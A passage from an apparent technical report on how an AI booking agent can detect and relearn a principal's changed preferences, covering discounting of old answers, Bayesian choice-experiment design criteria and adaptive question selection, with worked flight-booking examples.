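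The active methods perform worse because they use old answers to choose new questions, so they keep asking about preferences the person no longer has. When the change comes after 30 of 50 comparisons, the old answers also outnumber the new ones throughout. Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring early answers or weighting answers by age, but they didn't test either. Their results are therefore a reason not to trust old answers fully, but they provide little evidence about how active methods would perform if they sensibly ignored or discounted old answers.

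They also tested stable preferences under other difficulties. The Bayesian method kept its advantage when people made more errors on close calls, but lost most of it when the weights themselves varied from one question to the next. The advantage also shrank as people relied on more features that the learner couldn't see, such as the traveller's dislike of layovers, which has no weight in the model.

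It is much less clear how often real people change like this. As evidence, Keswani and colleagues cite the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, in which the weights shifted between sessions. But models fitted to so few answers would have differed a good deal even for perfectly consistent people. The simulated switches were also complete and instant, and the researchers left a comparison on real respondents to future work.

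Psychologists have found that people in unfamiliar situations form their preferences as they choose, so their first few choices may not match later ones. A principal's first few answers about a new kind of purchase may therefore deserve less weight than the tenth answer, even if nothing in the principal's life has changed.

### Giving all the old answers less weight

The simplest remedy is a power prior, which raises the likelihood of the old answers to a power a between 0 and 1:

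prior(β) ∝ L(β | old answers)^a × π₀(β).

Here β stands for the part-worths, L is the probability of the old answers given those part-worths, and π₀ is what the agent believed before it had any answers. The agent counts the old answers in full at a = 1 and ignores them at a = 0. Forty answers at a = 0.25 carry about as much information as ten counted in full.

Choosing a was long a matter of judgment. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives the value that best predicts new data:

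a* = d / (2ND + d),

where d is the number of weights, N the number of old answers, and D the average divergence per answer. D measures how differently the old and new preferences predict each answer, and is zero if they agree. Take 40 old answers, two weights, and old questions that were on average as sensitive to the change as the choice between flights A and B.

| Rise in the time weight | D | Best a | What 40 old answers are worth |
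|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 40 answers |
| 10% | 0.005 | 0.83 | 33 answers |
| 25% | 0.031 | 0.45 | 18 answers |
| 100% | 0.43 | 0.05 | 2 answers |

More old answers wouldn't help much in the last row, because their worth can never exceed d/(2D), about 2.3 answers. The formula is a large-sample approximation for models like this one, so such small numbers are rough. The agent doesn't need a precise value of D, since using twice the best a loses little accuracy. Giving old answers full weight is far more dangerous, because the loss of accuracy grows almost in proportion to the number of old answers. Reznik shows that using a large, incompatible set of old data at full weight is much worse than using no old data.

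Discounting all the old answers also works better than keeping a random few at full weight. But if the agent knows that the change happened when the baby arrived, it should give full weight to the answers the principal gave after that.

The agent could try to learn *a* from the new answers, but this works poorly. *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (Shen, 2023) proves that with enough data, the learned value falls to zero if the old and new data differ at all, and stays below one even when they agree perfectly. In Reznik's analysis, the fall to zero does no harm, because the best *a* also shrinks as old answers accumulate while their total worth levels off, but failing to reach one wastes good answers. An agent with few new answers has little to learn *a* from, so it may do better to set *a* based on how much change it suspects.

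### Letting doubt grow with time

A power prior needs a decision about when to discount. Two other methods let doubt grow continuously, and *Dynamic models to predict health outcomes* gives formulas for both. Exponential forgetting divides the variances by a factor λ slightly below 1 at each step:

new Σ = old Σ / λ.

With λ = 0.9 a month, an answer from a year ago counts 28% as much as one from today. The alternative treats the part-worths as a random walk, in which each weight takes a small random step every month. The agent then adds the variance of the steps, W:

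new Σ = old Σ + W.

If the time weight changes by a random monthly step with a standard deviation of 0.02, the agent's uncertainty about it doubles in a year, from 0.04 to 0.08. Forgetting increases the uncertainty about every weight by the same proportion, whereas W can be set separately for each weight, so a designer can let a taste in restaurants drift while keeping a food allergy almost fixed.

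Both methods suit slow change, but their estimates lag when the change is sudden. *PREFER* (2026), which describes a system for summarising product reviews, simulated a user whose interest moved steadily from one aspect of a product to another. Both versions of the system lagged behind the user because they learned only from feedback after each summary. The version that picked its evidence partly at random recovered better than the other, which kept favouring what it had learned early.

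The speed of forgetting can also depend on surprise. In *Learning and forgetting using reinforced Bayesian change detection*, an expected observation keeps the prior close to what the learner has already learned, while an unlikely one moves it back towards the original prior. This lets an agent adapt faster when an event such as the birth of a baby changes the user's preferences, but a careless answer is also surprising and can make the agent forget preferences that still hold. Since one reversal is more often a slip than a change, the agent should limit how much a single answer can make it forget.

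### Finding the attribute that changed

The new parent's views on legroom are as good as ever, so the agent should keep them and doubt the time weight. A mixture prior can do this. *From priors to performance* (2026), which compares ways of borrowing from historical data, describes a prior that is part old-data estimate and part vague distribution, with new data adjusting the share of each. That version accepts or doubts all the historical data together. An agent can give each attribute k its own mixture:

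p(β_k) = (1 − π_k) × (old estimate, narrow) + π_k × (original guess, wide),

where π_k is the chance that this attribute has changed. The agent can raise π_k when it has a reason to, such as parental leave in the calendar.

For simplicity, suppose there are only three possible explanations: nothing has changed, the weight on time has doubled, or money no longer matters because the employer pays. The principal accepts the offer to save ten hours for $600. The agent then asks whether saving one hour would also be worth $600.

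| Explanation | At the start | After accepting $600 for ten hours | If the principal also accepts $600 for one hour | If the principal refuses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 85% | 42% | 1% | 48% |
| Time weight doubled | 10% | 37% | 2% | 42% |
| Money no longer counts | 5% | 21% | 97% | 9% |

After the first answer, either the money weight or the time weight may have changed, so the agent should use its next question to tell which and leave legroom out of it. If the principal accepts the offer, the money weight has almost certainly changed. If the principal refuses, the money weight probably has not changed, but the time weight still might have. The 97% would be lower if the principal sometimes answers carelessly, because the logit model alone gives almost no probability to a mistake as large as paying $600 for an hour.

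Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, use a related idea to choose which language model's response a user should see. Their system predicts the user's rating and adds doubt only when the error is larger than that user's recent average:

new Σ = old Σ + η(r − r̂)² g gᵀ.

Here r is the rating, r̂ the prediction, g the features of the chosen response, and η a small constant. Doubt grows only in the direction of g, and never exceeds its level before the system had seen any data. If s out of d directions have changed, and the agent was about equally sure of all of them, uniform forgetting has to add d/s times as much total doubt to have the same effect in the changed directions. With 128 directions and about five changed, d/s is roughly 25.

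They tested the system on 1,500 people's ratings of responses from 21 language models, after reversing the ratings of half the users so that each one's favourite became the lowest rated. The average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, were as follows:

| Method | Average rating after the reversal |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.542 |
| Model that never updates | 0.541 |
| Forgetting everything beyond a recent window (best version) | 0.560 |
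| Updating, always picking the predicted best | 0.601 |
| Exploring more after errors, no added doubt | 0.616 |
| The same, with doubt added where predictions fail | 0.641 |

Without any reversal, the full system did about as well as always picking the predicted best (0.681 against 0.684), so selective doubt barely reduced performance. But the experiment applied artificial preference changes to real people's ratings. The reversal also flipped everything an affected user liked, so the experiment didn't test how the system handles someone who changes one taste and keeps the rest.

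One unexpected choice also isn't enough for the formula to identify which attribute's weight has changed. Flights A and B differ in both price and time, so an unexpected choice between them would add doubt about the combination of the two weights, and the agent would still need to ask another question to separate them.

### When the agent keeps notes instead of weights

An agent that keeps written notes rather than probabilities can use the method in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (Haret and Wallner, 2021). Suppose the notes rank hotel X above Y and Y above Z, but the principal now prefers Z to X, so the three statements form a cycle. The agent accepts the new statement and keeps every old comparison that doesn't conflict with it. It then restores the disputed comparisons in order of importance, skipping any that would recreate the cycle. Here it drops "Y above Z" if it trusts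 "X above Y" more, and drops both if it trusts them equally.

The method needs a ranking of the old comparisons, which an agent could base on how recent or explicit each one is. It also treats every new statement as correct, so a single mistaken statement can delete a preference that still holds.

Some agent memories already do something similar. For the invented user who gave up spicy food and pork, *VitaBench 2.0* compares a memory that a language model keeps rewriting with one that retrieves old records when they seem relevant. The rewritten memory crossed out the outdated tastes and kept the preferences that still held, even when the current request didn't involve them. The retrieval memory lost some current preferences among outdated records. Tests should also check for forgetting too much. Dey and colleagues gave about 10% of their invented users no preference changes at all, and included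 subtle changes that left the old preference valid.

### Starting again from other people

If almost everything has changed, the agent can discard its old estimates and restart from a population prior, which describes how preferences vary among other people. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* explains that refitting a medical model to new data alone reflects a new situation sooner, but relies on a smaller sample and can go wrong if the change was temporary. For example, a permanent restart would badly serve a principal who pays for short flights during a month with a broken leg.

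Under a normal population prior, the agent's estimate is a weighted average of the population mean and the principal's own new answers. The principal's share is

w = τ² / (τ² + s²),

where τ is the spread of preferences across people and s the standard error of the estimate from the principal's answers. If travellers value an hour at $60 on average with a spread of $20, and the principal's answers point to $80 with a standard error of $20, the agent should settle on $70. If more answers reduce the standard error to $10, it should move to $76.

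When no survey of other people exists, a language model can simulate respondents. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) had about 2,900 Americans and GPT-5.4 choose between pairs of life stories that varied in income, length of life and other respects. GPT-5.4 made the same choice as a given person about 66% of the time, while two people agreed 61% of the time. Its choices also implied dollar values for longer life and for hardship at work. These were within 50% of the human values when it answered directly, but off by 50% to 150% when it reasoned first.

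The model's choices seem to reflect the typical American's preferences rather than any particular person's. Giving the model a respondent's age, gender and family situation, or even their answers to eight attitude questions, made no meaningful difference. The researchers suggest using the model's choices as a source of priors, but say they can't establish whether a model's choices reflect one individual's preferences.

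Simulated answers can also be badly biased. In a pricing study reported in *Generative Augmented Inference of LLM-generated Data for Market Research* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language-model copies of individual shoppers bought 30% of the time, while the real rate was 44%. Wang (2024) found in *Large Language Models for Market Research* that simply substituting simulated answers for human ones can make bias worse and doesn't reduce the amount of human data needed.

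Correcting a language model's simulated choices with some human answers greatly reduces error. In *Agentic Economic Modeling*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) used a conjoint study of delivery options with more than four million observations. As a baseline, they estimated part-worths from 10% of the human data. Using raw language-model choices instead raised the average error by 0.11 percentage points. When they used the same 10% to learn how human choices differ from the model's, and corrected the simulated choices accordingly, the error fell by more than 16 points.

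Lu and colleagues go further and treat the model's output only as a clue to what people would choose. In a conjoint study of vaccines, the language model correctly predicted only 54% of people's choices, yet using its output this way halved the estimation error and cut the number of human answers needed by more than 75%. Their method is guaranteed to do at least as well as human data alone only if people answer a random sample of the questions. An agent that picks its questions deliberately doesn't meet that condition, so it should fit the correction on other people's answers and use the result only as a prior.

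That prior also has to be wide enough. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models' answers vary less than people's. If the value of an hour had a spread of $5 among simulated travellers instead of $20, the same new answers pointing to $80, with a standard error of $20, would move the agent's estimate from $60 to only $61.

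## Measuring what a set of questions can reveal

Once an agent knows which part-worths it doubts, it has to decide what to ask about them. Two questions can each take the principal ten seconds to answer, yet one may give the agent fourteen times as much information as the other. Under the logit model, the agent can calculate this difference before asking either question.

### The information in one question

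Let x be the difference between two options on each attribute. Flight B costs $200 more than flight A and takes five hours less, so x = (2, −5), with money in hundreds of dollars. Let p be the chance that the principal picks B, and let y be 1 if the principal does so and 0 if not. The log-likelihood of the answer is

ℓ(β) = y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p), where p = 1 / (1 + exp(−βᵀx)).

Its first derivative with respect to the part-worths β is (y − p)x, and its second derivative is −p(1 − p)xxᵀ. The answer y is missing from the second derivative, so the agent can calculate it in advance. With the sign reversed, this is the Fisher information:

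I(β) = p(1 − p) xxᵀ.

For flights A and B, xxᵀ is a two-by-two matrix with rows (4, −10) and (−10, 25). It shows which weights the answer can inform. If both flights had the same legroom, the entries for legroom would be zero and the answer would give no information about that weight. The factor p(1 − p) measures how unpredictable the answer is. It peaks at 0.25 when the principal is equally likely to pick either flight and approaches zero as the agent becomes certain of the choice.

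With the flight agent's old weights of −1.0 per $100 and −0.4 per hour, A and B tie, so the factor is 0.25. If the cheaper flight, still $200 less, were also five hours faster, its utility advantage would be 2 + 2 = 4, the principal would pick it 98% of the time, and the factor would be only 0.018. The agent would need about 14 such questions to collect as much information as it would from one question about A and B. *Simulation in discrete choice models evaluation* (Talebi, 2024) gives the formula for any number of options, in which the information also vanishes as one option comes to dominate the others.

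Information also grows with the square of the differences between the options. Paying $400 to save ten hours is another tie under the old weights, but it provides four times as much information as paying $200 to save five. The formula gives 400 times as much for paying $4,000 to save 100 hours, but it wrongly assumes that people judge absurd options as reliably as ordinary ones. An agent would learn little from that question, so it should ask only about flights the principal might really book.

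### Why two good questions can make a bad pair

If the errors in different answers are independent, the information in a set of questions is the sum

I(β) = Σ_s p_s(1 − p_s) x_s x_sᵀ.

This sum is the information matrix. With enough answers, its inverse, Ω, approximates the variances and covariances of the estimated part-worths. The determinant of the information matrix summarizes it in one number, which is larger when the questions allow all the part-worths to be estimated more precisely. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc.

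Suppose the agent asks about both ties, $200 for five hours and $400 for ten. The information matrix has rows (5, −12.5) and (−12.5, 31.25), and its determinant is 5 × 31.25 − 12.5² = 0. Each question is informative, but both test whether the principal values an hour at more than $40. A principal who values an hour at exactly $40 would be undecided on both questions, however much they care about time and money, so the answers can't determine the two weights separately.

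The pair improves if the agent keeps the $200 for five hours and replaces the other question with $200 for two hours. The principal would accept that offer only 23% of the time, so its factor is 0.178 instead of 0.25. But it trades money for time at a different rate. With two questions and two weights, the determinant is

p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) × (x₁₁x₂₂ − x₁₂x₂₁)² = 0.25 × 0.178 × 6² = 1.60.

This calculation relies on the old weights, which may have changed. If the time weight is really −0.8, the principal accepts $200 for five hours 88% of the time, and the factor for that question falls from 0.25 to 0.105. The other question becomes more informative, with a factor of 0.240, but not by enough to compensate, so the determinant drops to 0.91.

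*Optimal Designs for Discrete Choice Models via Graph Laplacians* (Röttger, Kahle and Schwabe, 2022) describes such designs as only locally optimal, meaning they are best for one assumed set of preferences. In the paper's simulations, asking every possible comparison equally often became less efficient as the options grew more unequal in appeal, and the best design used fewer distinct comparisons. So an agent gains more from choosing its questions carefully when the principal's preferences are strong, provided it roughly knows what they are.

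### Four ways to score a design

Design researchers use several criteria to turn the information matrix into a score. K is the number of weights.

| Criterion | What the design minimises | What it serves |
|---|---|---|
| D | The determinant of Ω, raised to the power 1/K | Precision of all the weights together |
| A | The average of the variances in Ω | Precision of the weights taken one by one |
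| G | The largest variance of any predicted choice probability | The worst prediction |
| V | The average variance of the predicted choice probabilities | The average prediction |

The quantity in the first row is the D-error, and a design with a low D-error is called D-efficient. For the pair with a determinant of 1.60, the D-error is 1/√1.60 = 0.79. If the time weight has doubled, the D-error rises to 1.05, and the agent would need about a third more answers to reach the precision it expected, because the D-error halves when the number of answers doubles.

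The D-criterion is popular partly because it ranks designs in the same order whatever the units. Talebi proves this and shows that changing the units can reverse the A-criterion's ranking. If the flight agent measured time in minutes instead of hours, the variance of the time weight would shrink by a factor of 3,600. An agent using the A-criterion would then choose questions almost entirely for what they reveal about money.

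The G- and V-criteria concern future choices. For a future choice between two options that differ by z, the variance of the predicted probability is approximately

[p(1 − p)]² zᵀΩz.

Kessels (2006), in *Optimal Designs for the Measurement of Consumer Preferences*, applied the G- and V-criteria to choice experiments in work with Peter Goos and Martina Vandebroek. They noted that researchers run these experiments to predict choices but had designed them mainly to estimate weights. For products with three attributes, they calculated the prediction variance for all 153 possible pairs, then used the average for the V-criterion and the largest value for the G-criterion. Ferrini and Scarpa also consider these criteria more useful when the aim is prediction.

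A booking agent needs to predict choices well and can do so without knowing every weight. It also has a prior, which changes the calculation. The inverse of the prior's covariance matrix Σ measures the information the agent already has, and the agent adds the new question's information to it. One more question then multiplies the determinant by

1 + p(1 − p) xᵀΣx.

The term xᵀΣx is the agent's uncertainty about the utility difference between the two options, so a useful question has an unpredictable answer and options the agent can't yet compare. If the standard deviations are 0.5 for the money weight and 0.2 for the time weight, A and B give xᵀΣx = 2² × 0.5² + 5² × 0.2² = 2, and the question multiplies the determinant by 1.5. Even two questions that trade money for time at the same rate are useful here, because the old answers provide some of the information the questions don't.

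Suppose the agent knows almost nothing about how the principal values lounge access. Its best guess is 0.5, or $50, with a standard deviation of 2. Asking whether the principal would pay $50 for a lounge multiplies the determinant by 2.0, so this question scores higher on the D-criterion than the one about A and B. But if none of the principal's usual airports has a lounge, the answer will hardly affect any booking. The question about A and B cuts the variance of the agent's prediction for a similar future choice by a third, while the lounge question cuts it by less than half a percent.

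If an agent knows roughly which bookings are coming, the V-criterion, averaged over those bookings, is the better starting point. The G-criterion suits a principal for whom one bad booking would be a disaster, but the agent should leave out choices that the principal will never face. If the agent has no idea what the principal will want next, the D-criterion is a reasonable default. It is also quicker to compute, and designs that score well on it tend to predict well.

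Even the V-criterion doesn't account for how much harm a mistake does. It gives most weight to predicting choices between nearly equal options, where booking the wrong flight does the principal little harm. The agent can weight each future choice by its stakes, which brings the score closer to the value of information.

### How balanced a question should be

Huber and Zwerina (1996), in *The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs*, consider four principles for building a set of choice tasks. Orthogonality means attributes vary independently across the set, so the researcher can separate their effects. If every fast flight is also expensive, the answers can't show which feature mattered. Level balance means each level of an attribute appears equally often. Minimal overlap means the options within a task share as few levels as possible, since a shared level reveals nothing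 about that attribute. Utility balance means the options are about equally attractive.

The first two principles come from linear models, where they give the most precise estimates. They also work well for choice tasks if all the part-worths are zero, because every option is then equally likely to be chosen and the information matrix takes the same form as in a linear model. Researchers who designed choice tasks this way were in effect assuming that respondents had no preference among the options. Huber and Zwerina replaced the zeros with reasonable guesses and made the options more equal in appeal. They report that this reduced the number of respondents needed for a given precision by 10% to 50% in five designs.

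The principles can conflict, and an agent repairing a model shouldn't follow every one. If it doubts only the weights on time and money, it should give both flights the same legroom. This violates minimal overlap, but only for an attribute the agent doesn't need to ask about, and it gives the principal less to read.

If every question is perfectly utility-balanced, the answers can't identify all the weights. In that case βᵀx = 0 for each question, so multiplying the information matrix by β gives zero and its determinant must be zero, however many attributes and questions there are. Kessels's first attempts at the most balanced designs possible had this problem, and Kessels had to replace some questions with slightly less balanced ones. The best designs under all four criteria were only moderately balanced, which Kessels presents as evidence against the view that good designs need maximum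 balance. They also had some overlap. In the designs made of pairs, 14% of the attribute comparisons violated minimal overlap under the D-criterion and 28% under the A-criterion.

The flight agent can calculate how far from balance its questions should be. Suppose both questions are about saving five hours and the agent can choose only the extra fares. With the old weights, the best pair is about $50 and $350. The principal would accept the cheaper offer 82% of the time and the more expensive one 18% of the time, and the determinant is 5.0, three times that of the earlier pair. Fares closer to $200 would make the two questions too similar, and fares further from it would make the answers too predictable.

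Kanninen (2002), in *Optimal Design for Multinomial Choice Experiments*, turned this idea into a general method that uses one attribute to control the response probabilities. Price is convenient because the designer can adjust it finely. With the other attributes fixed at the ends of their ranges, the best split of response probabilities is 82 to 18 for two weights and 74 to 26 for four, so the best questions become more balanced as the number of weights grows.

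The better offers reduce the number of answers the agent needs. Talebi gives a formula for the smallest sample that makes an estimated weight statistically distinguishable from zero. With no previous answers, the flight agent would need 52 answers using the earlier pair ($200 for five hours and $200 for two) but only 18 using the $50 and $350 offers. A principal is unlikely to answer even 18 questions about saving five hours, but an agent that keeps its old answers in a prior can ask far fewer.

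A balanced question works best when the agent is unsure of only one weight. If it knows the money weight, the information about the time weight is p(1 − p) times the square of the hours saved, and p(1 − p) is largest at a tie. So the agent should ask a balanced question when the principal has a new baby but the same income. If both weights may have changed, for example because the principal has also changed jobs, the agent should use fares on either side of the tie.

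### Designing for weights the agent isn't sure of

A tie under the old weights may not be one under the new weights. In 2001, Zsolt Sándor and Michel Wedel introduced a way to design choice tasks when the researcher is unsure of the weights. Instead of minimising the D-error for one guess, the designer minimises its average over a prior π:

D_B = ∫ [det Ω(β)]^(1/K) π(β) dβ.

In practice, the designer draws many possible sets of part-worths from the prior, calculates the D-error for each and averages the results. Kessels used 1,000 draws.

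Suppose the flight agent thinks it equally likely that an hour is still worth $40 and that it is now worth $80. It can again choose two extra fares to ask about for saving five hours.

| Extra fares | Determinant if an hour is worth $40 | Determinant if an hour is worth $80 | Average D-error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 and $350 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 0.63 |
| $250 and $550 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 0.63 |
| $150 and $450 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 0.52 |

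The pair in the last row works fairly well for both values, though it isn't the best for either, and it lowers the average D-error by about 18%. If the agent kept using the offers tuned to $40 when the true value was $80, it would need about 80% more answers than with offers tuned to $80.

Kessels reports that Bayesian designs generally outperform designs built on a single guess when the uncertainty is substantial. Bayesian designs suit re-elicitation because they take a prior as input, and the widened prior from the old answers can fill that role. Most of this research assumes that all respondents share the same part-worths. This assumption is doubtful for a crowd, but it holds for one principal as long as their preferences don't change between questions.

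### Searching for the best set

An agent asking about two attributes can find a good set of two questions by scoring every possible set. Six fares and six durations make 36 possible flights. Each question compares two flights, so there are 630 possible questions and about 198,000 sets of two, which a computer can score quickly. With five attributes of six levels each, there are 7,776 flights and about 30 million possible questions. That makes too many sets to score them all, so the designer needs a search algorithm.

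The modified Fedorov algorithm starts with a random design. It tries replacing one option with each candidate on a list, keeps the best replacement, and repeats this across the options until no single replacement improves the score. A design that differs in several places may still score better, so researchers restart from other random designs. Kessels used 200 starts. Coordinate exchange is faster because it changes only one attribute of one option at a time. For example, it might try each of the six durations for the second flight in the third question. It doesn't need a list of all possible flights.

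Both algorithms accept only improvements, so they can get stuck. Simulated annealing also makes small random changes, but it sometimes accepts a worse design. If a change lowers the score by Δ, the algorithm accepts it with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. This lets the algorithm escape from mediocre designs early on, and later it accepts almost only improvements. In *Constructing Bayesian Optimal Designs for Discrete Choice Experiments by Simulated Annealing*, Mao, Kessels and van der Zanden (2024) also raise the temperature again after 1,000 steps without an accepted change.

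Researchers compared annealing with coordinate exchange on designs with six attributes. Both methods had the same computing time, and coordinate exchange had 30 random starts. The table shows how efficient the coordinate exchange designs were relative to the annealing designs, averaged over 12 design sizes.

| Assumed preferences | Uncertain prior | More certain prior |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 96.4% | 98.5% |
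| Weak | 97.2% | 99.5% |

Annealing produced the better design in every case, most clearly when the prior was uncertain, as it would be after drift. But an efficiency of 96.4% means that the weaker design needs only about 4% more answers for the same precision. This difference matters in a survey of thousands of people, but it amounts to less than one extra question for an agent that asks five. The agent's assumptions about the weights have much more effect than its search algorithm.

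### When the assumed weights are wrong

*D-efficient or deficient?* (Walker, Wang and colleagues, 2018) tested how much wrong assumptions can damage a design. Simulated travellers chose between two ways to travel, each costing $1 to $22 and taking 30 to 72 minutes. Each design had 200 choice tasks. The researchers built several designs assuming that travellers valued an hour at $20, then calculated how precisely each design would recover true values from $0 to $100 an hour.

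The D-efficient design was the most precise when the true value was between $10 and $30. It was the least efficient of the designs below $5 and above $40, and deteriorated sharply from about $50. Bayesian designs were more robust if their prior was wide enough. With a prior standard deviation of $6 an hour, the Bayesian design also deteriorated sharply at around $50, but with $12 it did so only at about $80, roughly the same point as random and orthogonal designs. The value of the new parent's hour doubled, and a doubling from $20 to $40 would put it at the upper limit of the range in which this D-efficient design is useful.

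A two-stage design, which uses a small first sample to set the assumptions for the rest, didn't solve the problem. With 1,000 simulated respondents, 50 or 200 of them in the first stage, it did worse at moderate values of time than a single-stage design that used no prior assumptions and left out dominated tasks. The first-stage estimates can be far off, and treating them as exact repeats the original mistake. The second stage did better when the researchers accounted for the uncertainty in those estimates.

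Walker and colleagues also tested a real questionnaire about when Danish commuters leave for work. As the simulated commuters' true preferences moved away from the assumed ones, some standard errors rose by about 200%. A random design did about as well for some attributes and better for travel cost. They conclude that efficient designs are worth using only with excellent prior information, and an agent that suspects preferences have changed doesn't have that.

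Huber and Zwerina reached a more favourable conclusion from their own sensitivity analysis, in which strongly wrong assumptions reduced the gains from their designs but left them substantial. Part of the disagreement may come from how consistent the simulated people were. In the simulations by Walker and colleagues, one dollar was worth one unit of utility, so a traveller choosing between two equally fast options would pick the one that was $4 cheaper 98% of the time. If an hour was really worth $50, the answer to a question balanced at $20 would be almost certain and reveal almost nothing. Real people are less consistent. After a doubling, the flight agent's principal accepts the formerly balanced offer 88% of the time, so the question still provides some information, but less than half as much as before.

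The number of questions also matters. A survey with 200 random tasks will include plenty of useful ones, but an agent might ask only three questions, so it can't rely on chance as much. When time and cost vary independently, one option is both cheaper and faster in about half of random pairs, so the chance that three random questions all involve a trade-off is only about one in eight.

Removing dominated questions is a simple safeguard. When Walker and colleagues removed them from an orthogonal design, it performed nearly as well as the efficient designs between $10 and $30 and was the most robust design above $50. The filter depends only on the signs of the weights, which drift is unlikely to reverse. A principal may come to value an hour twice as much, but will hardly start to prefer longer and more expensive flights. The one remaining use for a dominated question is to check attention,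 since a wrong answer suggests that the principal is rushing.

These results favour giving an agent a wide prior and spreading its questions over several trade-off rates, with dominated options removed. Quan, Rose and colleagues likewise warn in *A comparison of algorithms for generating efficient choice experiments* that designs built on one exact set of weights quickly lose efficiency when those weights are wrong. All this evidence comes from calculations, simulated respondents and surveys. None of these studies tested the designs with an AI agent questioning its principal.

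### When balanced questions are harder to answer

The formula p(1 − p)xxᵀ accounts for answers being less predictable when the options are nearly equally attractive, but it treats the scale parameter µ as the same for easy and hard questions. If hard questions make people more careless, µ falls, and the information falls in proportion to µ². For example, if a perfectly balanced question halves µ, its factor drops from 0.25 to 0.06, well below the 0.15 of an easier question that splits answers 82 to 18.

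Some evidence suggests that balance makes questions harder. *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (2004) examines a popular method that balances each question using the respondent's earlier answers. In one set of real answers, the response errors were at least as large as with ordinary orthogonal questions, contrary to what practitioners had assumed. That method asks people how strongly they prefer one option, so the result may not carry over fully to simple choices. The unstable answers to close calls in the kidney studies are less direct evidence and don't prove the point, because the logit model predicts them even at a constant µ.

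Balancing questions in this way can also distort the estimates. For products with two yes-or-no features, *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* proves that the method overestimates both part-worths, and the smaller one proportionally more. An agent that used this method could overestimate how much its principal cares about minor features, such as legroom.

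## Choosing each question from the answers so far

The designs described so far fix every question before the principal answers the first one, which can waste questions. For example, an agent might be unsure whether an hour is worth $40 or $80 to the principal, and plan to offer to save them five hours for $150 and then for $450. If the principal turns down the first offer, the agent can be 87% sure that they will turn down the second. It would learn more about the value of an hour by offering to save the five hours for $300 instead.

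An adaptive method makes this kind of change after every answer, by repeating a loop:

1. Start from a prior over the part-worths, such as the old estimates with some variances widened.
2. List candidate questions.
3. Score each one by what the agent can expect to gain from the answer.
4. Ask the question with the best score.
5. Update the prior with the answer.
6. Stop if no remaining question is worth asking. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

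Some adaptive surveys change their questions from one respondent to the next. *Adaptive Randomization in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Gosciak, Molitor and Lundberg, 2026) describes experiments in which each respondent sees one pair of profiles, and the choices of earlier respondents determine which pair is likely to come next. An agent with one principal has far fewer answers to work with, so a single mistake can affect everything it asks afterwards.

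### Cutting down the possible weights

The older commercial method, adaptive conjoint analysis, asks people how strongly they prefer one option to another, and balances its questions in the way that can inflate small part-worths. *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Simester, 2004) proposed a geometric alternative that only asks people to choose an option.

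Each possible set of part-worths can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension per part-worth. If people never make errors, each choice rules out all the points on one side of a line, or of a plane when there are more dimensions. The remaining points form a polyhedron, and a good question shrinks it quickly. If the two answers are equally likely, half of the polyhedron remains after either answer. If their probabilities are 80% and 20%, an average of 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% remains.

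Many cuts can divide a region in half. When the region is long and thin, the method cuts across its longest axis, along which the weights are least certain. An agent that knows the value of an hour to within $5 but has no idea what legroom is worth would ask about legroom. The algorithm finds the region's centre and longest axis, then the two points where that axis meets the boundary. Each point is a set of part-worths, and the algorithm builds an option that would appeal to someone with those part-worths. If the principal picks one option out of four, that answer makes three cuts, because it shows that the principal prefers the chosen option to each of the other three.

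Toubia and colleagues compared the polyhedral method in simulations with random questions, orthogonal designs and efficient designs based on other people's answers. It did well in many conditions, particularly when people differed a lot and had strong preferences relative to their errors. They also used it in a survey of 354 people about executive education programmes. An earlier version, which asked people how strong their preferences were, was compared in simulations with random questions, D-efficient designs and adaptive conjoint analysis. It was best or tied for best in every condition when there were few questions, but fixed efficient designs did better in some conditions when there were many. The result for few questions matters more to an agent that will ask only a handful.

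When there are only two weights to estimate, one for money and one for time, the polyhedral method repeatedly halves a range. Suppose the agent knows that an hour is worth between $20 and $100 to the user. It offers to save the user time at $60 an hour, and the answer cuts the range in half. Five correct answers narrow the range to $2.50. But if each answer has a 15% chance of being wrong, the chance that all five are right is 44%.

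The table shows what happens when an hour is worth $50 to the principal but the principal accepts the first offer by mistake. The last two columns are for an agent that allows for a 15% error rate and always asks about the middle of its distribution.

| Question | Offer per hour, halving the range | Answer | Range left | Offer per hour, allowing for errors | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 | Yes (a slip) | $60 to $100 | $60 | Yes (a slip) |
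| 2 | $80 | No | $60 to $80 | $76 | No |
| 3 | $70 | No | $60 to $70 | $67 | No |
| 4 | $65 | No | $60 to $65 | $61 | No |
| 5 | $62.50 | No | $60 to $62.50 | $47 | Yes |

The first agent never asks about amounts below $60 again and becomes certain of a range that excludes the true value. After four answers, the second agent estimates a 74% chance that an hour is worth less than $60, so it asks about those amounts again.

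*Probabilistic polyhedral methods for adaptive choice-based conjoint analysis* identifies two weaknesses in the original method, this spread of errors and the implicit assumption that all part-worths are equally likely at the start. In simulations, question selection improved when the method allowed for response error and used an informative prior. Drift makes the first weakness worse. If the agent keeps old answers as firm limits on the value of an hour, say $35 to $45, no new question can move its estimate to $80. To follow such a change, the agent has to turn those limits into probabilities or drop them.

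Working with probabilities takes more computation. *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* explains that a full Bayesian update often requires an integral over all the part-worths at once, which makes searching for the best question impractical. An agent comparing a few explanations of a surprising booking doesn't have this problem because it can add up the cases one by one.

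### Expected information gain

Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy. For a set of explanations with probabilities p_k,

H = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k.

The unit is the bit, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it. The agent can also calculate it from the answers:

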